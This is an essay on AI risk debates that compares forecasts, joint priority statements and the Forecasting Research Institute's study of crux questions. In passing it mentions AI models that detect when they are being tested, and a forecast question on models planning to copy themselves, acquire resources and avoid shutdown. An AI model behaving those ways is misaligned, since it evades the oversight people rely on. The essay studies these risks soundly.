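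The best recent example in AI comes from two teams with very different forecasts. In April 2025 one team published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. The other published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, members of both teams listed what they agreed on in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

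They agree that the law should make leading developers disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should evaluate AI systems during and after training, and that whistleblowers should have stronger protection. They also agree that governments should build the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing, and that current AI systems shouldn't have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They describe many such actions as "sensible in any possible future world".

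Their beliefs remained far apart. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. The *AI as Normal Technology* authors expected humans to keep outperforming the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had argued against six of the other side's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits to AI progress. The other team's guide to *AI as Normal Technology* had a section on why it's hard to find a middle ground between the two views, and the joint essay didn't find one either. Its authors moved to particulars instead, as Sunstein's judges do.

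This is good evidence of stability across people, because the range of beliefs is so wide, but weaker evidence of stability over time. The *AI 2027* authors had moved their median dates back by two to four years since April, and the joint essay expressed hope for legislation that people could support whatever their timeline. But a list published on one date can't show whether its authors will still support the same measures after events have tested their forecasts. The list was also written to describe common ground, so its length doesn't show how much its authors would agree on if someone else chose the questions.

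The Asterisk essay also contains a likely hard case. Both teams support research on alignment (training AI to behave as people intend) and on ways to control AI systems that may be misaligned. But the *AI 2027* team expects control methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers it extremely important to solve alignment first. The other team has more confidence in control. A regulator deciding whether to permit a very capable system with strong controls and doubtful alignment might well get opposite advice from the two teams.

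### Surveys and joint lists of priorities

Agreement between two small teams doesn't show what the rest of the field would recommend. Rethink Priorities came closer to measuring that in its late 2022 survey. It asked 107 respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of the 53 intermediate goals. It also asked how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was and when they expected transformative AI.

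With that combination, someone who had the individual answers could test whether people who consider catastrophe likely want to fund the same goals as people who consider it unlikely. But Rethink Priorities shared its summary of the results only on request, and asked readers to follow a policy on passing the information along. It expected to approve every request, but an outsider still has to ask to find out which goals had broad support. More than half of the people invited also didn't answer, and they may have had different views.

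One of the survey's authors later commented that ChatGPT and other events had greatly changed the work to be done in AI governance, for example by opening policy windows, and that readers might now notice odd omissions. Because the available options had changed, a recommendation may still be the best on a 2022 list without being the best thing to do today.

Joint statements of research priorities document newer agreements. Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann, Stephen Casper and colleagues coordinated the writing of *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). It came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and researchers from leading Chinese institutions. It divides technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

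A second conference in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev as lead writers and participants from 13 countries. It keeps the three areas and adds a fourth, societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures and misuse that aren't prevented. The 2025 version covered this in a subsection under control. The new version also puts more emphasis on problems that had grown during the year, such as AI models that detect when they are being tested.

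This recommendation appears to have held steady both across countries and over time. The stability across countries is some evidence of convergence, since American and Chinese developers compete with each other and their governments distrust each other. The stability over time is weaker evidence, because the 2026 document is an update of the 2025 one, and all eight members of the 2025 planning committee sat on the 2026 steering committee. People who edit last year's text tend to keep most of it. It would be much stronger evidence if a new group had arrived at the same areas from scratch.

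The process also made it easy to agree. The organizers circulated a draft, collected comments over several rounds, and in 2025 tried to include the topics researchers suggested. This can produce a list that nobody strongly objects to, but it doesn't show how many participants would rank any particular item first. Both documents also exclude research on AI policy, so they leave out much of what macrostrategy researchers argue about, including whether to slow AI development.

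### When agreement is cheap

Some recommendations stay stable because they require very little of anyone. Vague advice is one example, because each person reads into it the action they already wanted. Stix and Maas contrast "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" with a certification scheme that requires particular safety tests. They note that the many recent codes of AI ethics show some convergence, but that critics find them hard to put into practice and suspect that the shared wording hides disagreements about what the codes require. Dryzek and Niemeyer give a similar example, in which environmentalists accept "responsible development", even if it isn't their first choice, because they expect irresponsible development otherwise.

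Specific advice, such as improving cybersecurity at AI developers, can also suit almost any belief. The 2026 Singapore document treats this as an advantage, arguing that agreement on research priorities often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety standards.

Unlike vague advice, specific advice of this sort can be very useful, and its popularity doesn't count against it. A funder can act on it before anyone settles the deeper disputes. But a recommendation is weak evidence of what people believe about those disputes. In the two-action example, someone who recommends A reveals only that they consider the first world less than 50% likely. If an action is the best one in both worlds, someone who recommends it reveals nothing about which world they expect. Similarly, the agreement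 on independent audits isn't evidence that the two teams have moved any closer on whether superintelligence is coming, because each would want audits anyway.

One way to test how much people agree is to ask them to make trade-offs. More than 100 people can endorse a list that includes both tests for dangerous capabilities and research on societal resilience, because endorsing one doesn't require giving up any of the other. If the same people had to divide $100 million among the items, they might divide it very differently, and a funder would learn more from those differences than from the list. For policy measures, the equivalent is to ask what should happen when a measure interferes with someone's plans. Two groups that both support audits could be asked whether a company should stop training a model that fails one, and for how long.

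## Disputes narrowed to clear questions

Two groups may both support audits but disagree about what should follow a failed one. If they find the underlying question that explains why they differ, and both accept that it matters, the dispute has narrowed, even if nobody has changed their mind.

### Cruxes and double cruxes

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. *Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in a Center for Applied Rationality handbook, gives the example of someone who supports school dress codes because they reduce distraction and weaken class distinctions. If evidence showed that dress codes do neither, that person might well drop the view or discover that they had other reasons for it.

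A *double crux* is a question whose answer would change either side's mind. Suppose one person supports school uniforms because she thinks they prevent bullying, and another opposes them because he thinks they don't. Sabien counts the search for a double crux as successful once both agree that schools should have uniforms if they prevent bullying and shouldn't if they don't, even though the two may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying.

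In the earlier example of a funder choosing between outside tests and a campaign to slow AI in one country, whether other countries would follow is a double crux. The people at 48% and 52% would both back the campaign if they learned that other countries would follow, and both would fund the tests if they learned that others would race ahead. But it isn't a crux for someone who thinks the campaign would achieve almost nothing even if other countries followed, because that person would choose the tests either way.

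Such mismatches are a problem for the method, which Sabien describes as tentative and not yet formally studied. Many views also rest on a dozen moderately strong reasons, so losing any one of them changes little. People with such views can still rank their reasons by how much each would change their minds, and start with the most important.

People also misreport their cruxes. Pablo describes the related idea of a *true rejection* in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. An objection isn't a critic's true rejection if the critic would still reject the view after the objection was fully answered. For example, a person who opposes a slowdown because "China won't stop" could be asked whether they would support one that China had verifiably joined, and if they say no, China wasn't the crux.

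### What makes a question well-posed

Even a sincere crux is of little use if nobody can settle it. A well-posed question needs shared terms, an agreed method for finding the answer, and a statement of how the answer would bear on the larger dispute.

People who use the same term can easily assume they mean the same thing by it. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he found that the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

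Two people could look at the same economy in 2030 and give different answers to the question "Will AI have transformed the economy by 2030?" because there is no agreed way to settle it. The question "Will official US unemployment exceed 10% in 2030?" can be settled by checking the published figures. But the answer may not affect anyone's view of AI policy, so people also need to say beforehand what they would conclude from each possible result. In practice, questions that are easier to check are often less closely tied to the dispute that prompted them.

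### Narrowing "is racing bad?"

"Is it bad to race to build advanced AI?" meets none of these conditions. To begin with, it doesn't specify which race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the actual race is mostly between companies based in the United States, and that the story of an American race against China began as a fiction. Someone worried about the companies and someone worried about China could argue over the question without realizing they mean different races.

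For the race between countries, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, offer a definition. AGI here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. An actor races to AGI if its decisions about frontier AI are driven mainly by the goal of speeding up its own development and getting there first. They find four assumptions behind the view that a country should do this:

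- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while rivals don't can dominate the world.
- The country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that power.
- Someone else is racing already, or is likely to.

The vague question has become "is racing in a country's own interest?", and people can accept or reject the assumptions one at a time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, but they grant that it may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. An advocate of racing could accept that point, and the two sides could then discuss whether one country's decision to race affects its rival's.

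However, the definition concerns national self-interest, so it doesn't address whether an American victory would be better for the world. It also leaves out governments that want fast AI progress for economic growth and don't expect anyone to dominate.

The question of whether a race between companies is bad also needs narrowing, starting with the word "bad". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists several ways in which racing could make humans more likely to lose control of AI. It could leave less time for alignment research, divert resources from safety, make cooperation harder and encourage secrecy. A narrower question, based only on the first of these, is whether an extra month of development time would lower the chance of catastrophe. This leaves out the other three, as well as the medical and economic benefits that a delay would postpone.

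*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models the question mathematically. In the model, danger comes from using existing models and from training stronger ones, and safety knowledge reduces both. Waiting a month adds exposure to existing models but gives safety researchers more time to learn before stronger ones arrive. With the paper's illustrative numbers, a month of safety research cuts all later danger by about 8%, so waiting helps if that reduction exceeds the danger of one more month with existing models. If researchers learned nothing in that month, waiting would only add danger.

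The usefulness of a delay depends heavily on how much safety researchers learn in a month. The baseline in Gan's analysis is that they learn equally fast at every level of AI capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument for racing based on the premise that alignment research advances mainly when researchers have more capable models to study and to help with the work. The two sides could ask whether researchers could have obtained most of last year's important safety results with models a year older. A panel that both sides trust could review the results and answer. If it said yes, a delay would look more useful, though last year's results may be a poor guide to research on AI that is far more capable than people.

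A second question is whether rivals would slow down if one company did. In Gan's model they slow only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. In the baseline, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario, so a critic can reject them. A well-posed version of the question would be "If one leading company cuts the share of its computing power that it uses to make models more capable, will its rivals cut theirs within a year?" Observers could check this if the companies disclosed those figures. However, this version leaves out what governments would do, including whether they would impose the common rule.

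A third question is how competitors respond to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly in how safely they played, although the researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people play more safely. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. The evidence that falling behind had a similar effect was weaker, because that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

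This question had clear terms and a test chosen in advance, but its link to the original dispute is weak. Everyone in the experiment faced the same competition, so the results can't show whether competition makes people less careful. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, while an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Two people who disagree about racing still agree on something if they accept the same list of questions. Dryzek and Niemeyer call this kind of agreement *meta-consensus*, and they describe one form of it for each of their three types of consensus.

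*Normative meta-consensus* is agreement that the other side's values are legitimate. In one case, 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who campaigned against gay rights, met to advise Colorado on HIV policy. Neither side gave up its values, but they agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with a range of moral views. Each side also accepted a measure it still found objectionable. The activists accepted moral education in schools, and the Christians accepted sexually explicit material for the gay community.

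*Epistemic meta-consensus* is agreement that the disputed beliefs are credible and relevant. Kapoor and Narayanan moved toward it when they acknowledged that the whole thesis of *AI as Normal Technology* might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI began to improve itself. The Asterisk essay quotes the remark.

*Preference meta-consensus* is agreement on the nature of the choice, which can be about which options are acceptable or how to arrange them. One useful arrangement is a line. A person's ranking is *single-peaked* if they have a favorite point on the line and like options less the further they are from it in either direction.

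Take a single policy lever, the length of time for which a company must stop training a model that fails an audit. Three equally large groups rank three options:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No stop | One month | One year |
| B | One month | One year | No stop |
| C | One year | One month | No stop |

All three rankings are single-peaked when the options are ordered from shortest to longest. B and C prefer one month to no stop, and A and B prefer it to one year, so one month wins however the votes are organized.

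Now suppose group C decides that a month would disrupt the company without leaving time to fix anything. It still ranks one year first, but now ranks no stop second and one month last. This ranking isn't single-peaked, and the majority's preferences now form a cycle in which no stop beats one month, one month beats one year, and one year beats no stop. Whoever sets the order of the votes can get any result. If the first vote is between no stop and one month, for example, no stop wins and then loses to one year.

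With single-peaked rankings and an odd number of voters, this can't happen. If we line the voters up by their favorite length, the middle voter's favorite beats anything longer, because that voter and everyone who wants a shorter stop prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to anything shorter. The voters don't have to agree on the best length, but they do have to see the choice as one of length. If the proposals also differ in who carries out the audits, the choice has a second dimension and the guarantee no longer holds.

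### Why narrowing can be progress

People can learn a lot about a dispute without moving closer to agreement on the main question. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers grants that philosophers have settled many smaller claims. They are especially good at settling negative claims, which rule out a particular view, and they often converge on conditional claims.

Gan's model is a counterexample to the claim that slower development is always safer, since under some consistent assumptions a delay only adds exposure. The two teams that wrote the Asterisk essay agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, the world won't be normal, and the normal-technology view will have failed or lost its usefulness.

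Narrowing a dispute also helps people decide what to research. Both teams accept that AI systems do better on benchmarks (standard tests) than in real work, but they disagree about the size of the gap. A funder can help settle their dispute by paying someone to measure the gap. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) addresses a closely related problem.

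The teams' deepest disagreement is harder to study. The AI Futures Project says its biggest difference with the other side is that it expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and expects the resulting models to overcome the limits the other side points to. Kapoor and Narayanan think bottlenecks outside the lab would keep such a loop from producing superintelligence, so the start of a loop would weaken their view without refuting it. A better double crux is whether capabilities jump once AI can do AI research on its own, but the teams would learn the answer only when it might be too late to prepare. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both teams spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future that could be tested earlier, and found none. They have since planned to develop measurements that would distinguish the two futures in advance.

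### Sophisticated disagreement

Chalmers is much less optimistic about where argument leads. A philosophical argument for a strong conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. The usual result is "sophisticated disagreement". Defenders of a view learn what else they must believe to escape an objection and replace the crude version with a refined one, which then goes through the same process. Chalmers compares the surviving views to a fractal, with new detail at every scale and few large regions eliminated.

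Suppose critics of slowing down AI development say that it would hand the lead to China, so advocates propose an international agreement. Critics reply that nobody could verify it, and advocates suggest monitoring computer chips. Critics then point out that better algorithms need fewer chips. Both sides now know more, but one question has become several and neither side has given up its view.

The conditional in the Asterisk essay could also be more precise. Kapoor and Narayanan say their framework could remain helpful if strong AGI arrived more gradually. That may be reasonable, but both teams could then agree that strong AGI exists and still dispute who was right.

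Chalmers also holds that conditional claims don't answer the big questions. Everyone might agree that companies should slow down if a delay would lower the danger and rivals would follow, but a regulator would still need to know whether those conditions hold. Evidence may eventually show whether they do, but in philosophy evidence seldom settles a dispute, because the extra premises needed to get from evidence to a conclusion are often as controversial as the conclusion. People could observe whether rivals follow a company that slows down. It is much harder to establish whether a delay lowers the danger, so narrowing the dispute to that question may help less.

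A group can also agree on the wrong question because someone has steered it there. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest that this happened in Australia's debate about becoming a republic, where opponents of the proposed model successfully portrayed it as a "politician's republic". The debate became mainly about whether the model was elitist, and a sample of citizens came to see the choice as one between republic and monarchy only after they had deliberated. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* argues that people use the story of a US-China race to justify policies that favor AI companies. If so, researchers who agree that the question is how America can stay ahead have narrowed the dispute in one side's favor.

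### Telling narrowing from fragmentation

A simple way to test whether a dispute has narrowed is to list the unresolved cruxes that both sides accept and review the list a year later. If people have settled four of eight cruxes and added one, the dispute has probably narrowed. If they have settled none and each has split into three, it has probably fragmented. The count can mislead, because splitting a hard question into three easy ones is progress, and people sometimes drop a question out of boredom. It helps to record why each question left the list and whether answering the new ones would settle the old one.

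People can also commit in advance to how they would update. Someone might write, "I think there's a 70% chance that a delay would help. If last year's safety results needed the newest models, I'll go down to 40%, and if they didn't, I'll go up to 80%." If they would stay at 70% either way, that question is not a crux for them.

Such commitments can be too loose. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports Narayanan saying he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025–26. This specifies an event and a date, but people could still argue about what counts as "fairly general-purpose", and it's unclear how large a change "significantly" means.

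Another test compares reasons with recommendations. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) argue in *The Ends of Deliberation* that after good deliberation, people should agree on what to do if and only if they agree on the relevant reasons. Researchers could give their answers to the cruxes and, separately, their advice on slowing AI. If the answers don't predict the advice, the list of cruxes has probably missed something that drives the dispute. An incompletely theorized agreement would also fail this test, even if it was useful, because its supporters agree on the action for different reasons.

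The best evidence on whether a dispute has narrowed comes after someone has answered one of the questions. If people then change their estimates by about as much as they said they would, the question was a real crux. If they decide that it never mattered much, answering it has shortened the list of questions without narrowing the dispute.

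## A test: opposed groups look for cruxes about AI risk

People who disagree about AI often propose cruxes, but they rarely measure how much each one matters. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure this in an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work out together what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and published a peer-reviewed article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*.

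The groups disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had already seen this disagreement in a tournament it ran in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments, so the institute recruited two smaller groups and gave them more time.

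The 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the institute expected them to give estimates above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes.

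| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about 5 percentage points, so the groups converged slightly on an answer, but argument seems to explain only part of the change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of policy responses to AI risk. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4, and regulators and the public were starting to react. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

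### Four possible explanations

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for why the groups disagreed:

| Possible explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| They hadn't engaged with or understood each other's arguments | Evidence against |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | Explains little |
| They expected different things in the longer run | Substantial evidence for |
| They had different worldviews, beyond the subject of AI | Seems likely, but studied only informally |

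The evidence that the groups engaged with each other is that each could list the other's best arguments in roughly the other's words. Concerned participants knew, for example, that skeptics thought it very hard to kill literally everyone. The paper's summary calls this evidence "moderate", but its conclusion calls it "strong". "Moderate" seems right, because the skeptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum post about the project pointed out this omission.

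Most of the work went into testing the second explanation. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before the end of 2030. Each participant estimated how likely a "yes" was, and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the answer turned out to be "yes".

### Measuring a crux

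The institute scored each question in two ways. *Value of information* measures how much one person expects to learn from the answer. Call the catastrophe U and a "yes" on the crux C, so that P(U|C) is the person's probability of catastrophe if the answer is yes. Then

value of information = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability is from an old one:

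KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The score is zero if the person's estimate doesn't move. A question therefore scores well if its answer is uncertain and would change the estimate a lot. The institute used logarithms because it thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. It also compared each score with the highest possible one, which a person would get from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

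*Value of discrimination* measures how much closer two people would get. If their estimates are a and b, their disagreement is

D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a) = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

and

value of discrimination = D now − [P(C) × D if yes + P(not C) × D if no]

The two people may disagree about P(C), so the institute used the geometric mean of their odds. The score is positive if learning the answer would, on average, reduce their disagreement, and negative if it would increase it.

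An invented case with the plain gap in percentage points makes this easier to follow. Suppose A puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and B puts it at 1%:

| | Chance of "yes" | Estimate now | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 25% | 35% | 20.7% |
| B | 10% | 1% | 4% | 0.7% |
| Gap in points | | 24 | 31 | 20 |

The last column follows from the others, because a person's current estimate must equal the average of their two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. For A, 0.3 × 35% + 0.7 × 20.7% = 25%.

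If we take the chance of a "yes" to be 20%, halfway between their views, the expected gap is 0.2 × 31 + 0.8 × 20, or about 22 points, slightly less than the current 24. But a "yes" would widen the gap to 31 points, even though both A and B would have become more worried. Whether that counts as moving apart depends on the measure. The ratio of A's estimate to B's would fall from 25 to about 9, so on the institute's logarithmic measure they would disagree slightly less after a "yes" too.

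The expected narrowing comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely a "yes" is. Neither person can expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, so each expects only the other's to move. A thinks B will end up at about 1.7% on average, and B thinks A will end up at about 22%. If they both gave "yes" the same chance, their average future estimates would still be 25% and 1%, and the expected gap couldn't be below 24 points. A crux can still be worth investigating in that case, but neither side should expect the answer to narrow the gap.

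One skeptic applied this logic to their own forecast during the project. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upward, then realized that it must already be too low and multiplied it by ten. The same logic limits how much skeptics can expect any question to raise their forecasts. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it ever going above 1%.

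### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether the evaluation group METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can make effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment.

With 11 people on each side, there were 121 possible pairs of opponents. This question was the best crux for 49 of those pairs, if two slightly different versions of it are counted together. The runner-up was the best crux for only seven.

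Even so, its expected effect was small. The middle pair on this measure were "Blake", a skeptic at 0.2%, and "Yael", a concerned participant at 22.9% (both aliases). Blake put the chance of a "yes" at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, for a combined estimate of about 22%. A "yes" would widen their gap from 22.7 points to about 30, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. They should expect learning the answer to reduce their disagreement by about 5% on the logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a fall of 1.2 percentage points, although weighting the two gaps directly gives about 1 point.

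Most of the expected narrowing would come from concerned participants becoming less worried after a "no", which would mean years of further AI progress without the feared abilities appearing. The median concerned participant would then go from 25% to about 23%. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but thought a "yes" only 1% likely. Concerned participants disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

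So the dispute narrowed a little, to a question both groups found relevant. But nearly all of the disagreement would remain whether the answer was yes or no.

### Different cruxes for different people

Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one group. This table shows the concerned group's three strongest questions, then the skeptics' two strongest. For comparison, the median estimate at the start was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the skeptics.

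| By 2030, will … | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: estimate if yes | Skeptics: chance of "yes" | Skeptics: estimate if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| two major powers be officially at war for a year? | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| evaluators find the dangerous capabilities? | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
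| the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| top superforecasters be at least 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100? | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

Each group's strongest crux was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The authors think participants assumed that only something important would persuade those people, and weren't planning to defer to them. The median skeptic wouldn't move if the alignment researchers halved their risk estimates. Learning whether the researchers had become less worried would probably push the groups further apart. The researchers most likely won't become less worried, and then the concerned participants would become more worried while the skeptics stayed where they were.

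Some popular topics turned out not to be cruxes. The median concerned participant thought it 80% likely that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release, and the median skeptic thought it 10% likely, but learning the answer wouldn't change either one's estimate of the risk. Neither would learning whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year.

Participants disagreed about whether a much larger boom would be cause for more worry or less. Asked about a year of more than 15% world economic growth by 2070, ten said it would make them more worried, eight less worried, and four neither. Those who would worry less thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI. This question mattered more to the concerned group than any other, so a funder might have mistaken it for a good crux. But waiting for the result wouldn't settle the dispute,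 because participants would draw opposite conclusions from it.

The exact ranking of the questions deserves little weight. When the researchers drew repeated random samples from their participants, only a few questions kept their rank. Many of the forecasts were also rushed. After about ten minutes, the concerned group's median forecast was a 37% chance of catastrophe if two escalating AI disasters occurred before 2030. After about an hour on nearly the same question, the group's median was 17%. Others may also find better cruxes. In a companion study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions, which they also scored by value of information.

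### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups came much closer to agreeing when the institute asked about the next thousand years instead of the period to 2100, and about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI. Besides extinction, these included the loss of half the human population and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
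|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians for separate questions, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

The concerned group thus gave about a 40% chance of such an outcome within a thousand years, and the skeptics about 30%. Much of the gap between the groups closed because the set of outcomes was widened beyond existential catastrophe. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe, but less than five times as high for the wider set.

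Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the skeptics. Skeptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that AI would be slow to acquire physical abilities, and that societies might decide not to deploy it widely.

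This agreement is useful, but it isn't convergence over time, because nobody had to change their mind to produce it. Both groups see a 30% to 40% chance of severe harm from AI, but they would still give a funder deciding what to do this decade very different answers about how urgent the danger is. Someone who read only the shared estimate could think the dispute had almost ended.

The institute didn't ask participants what anyone should do, so the project can't show whether their recommendations were closer than their forecasts. They may have been closer. Several skeptics described their own estimates as worryingly high, and one argued that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Those figures are close to the groups' actual forecasts. The median skeptic put the chance of AI killing that many people by 2100 at 1%, and the median concerned participant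 put it at 32%.

### Worldviews

That leaves the fourth explanation. Skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly and that a long chain of events would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and thought a long chain of events would have to go right for humanity to survive. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments.

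Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's post questioned whether this was a difference in worldview. One pointed out that we would first need to know whether the concerned group reasons this way about other subjects or only about AI. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a more elaborate argument, whatever kind of argument they prefer, while someone who expects no break can point to the past. The project covered only one topic, so it can't separate these possibilities. The groups were also small and chosen because they disagreed, so they don't show how common either way of thinking is among researchers.

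### Checking the forecasts

Most of the questions have a deadline of 2030, when people will be able to compare the forecasts with events. Some answers should be fairly easy to determine, such as whether AI has been responsible for solving one of several famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. The skeptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. Both groups said the answer would barely change their estimates of AI risk. The concerned group's median estimate would be 20% after a "yes" and about 24% after a "no", and the skeptics' would be 0.12% and 0.10%.

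The dangerous-capabilities question is harder to judge. A "yes" requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities. If AI agents broke into a company's computers, for example, that would be the sort of real-world demonstration skeptics had asked for, but it wouldn't show that a model can copy itself or avoid being shut down. People could also disagree about how well a model has to perform. One skeptic had warned that AI might only barely meet the criteria, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post thought humans would need a team of engineers to meet one version of a criterion.

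If the answer is yes, we can check the 2023 forecasts by seeing whether the median skeptic moves from 0.1% to about 1%. The project gives some reason to doubt these forecasts. Concerned participants often said that particular new policies would barely change their estimates, yet within the eight weeks a few of them lowered their estimates substantially, one from 60% to 30%, because policymakers were paying attention. People may be bad at predicting what will change their minds, which would weaken any method that relies on asking them.

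### Mapping the dispute from podcasts

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) instead examines how people argue when nobody has asked them for a crux. It uses several language models to analyze what guests said about AI risk on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. The models extract 1,943 conclusions and their supporting premises, and sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The paper then compares optimists with pessimists, including people who had never met.

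On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and causal claims. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions. One guest accepted that an artificial partner had reduced people's measured loneliness but denied that this was the kind of good worth measuring.

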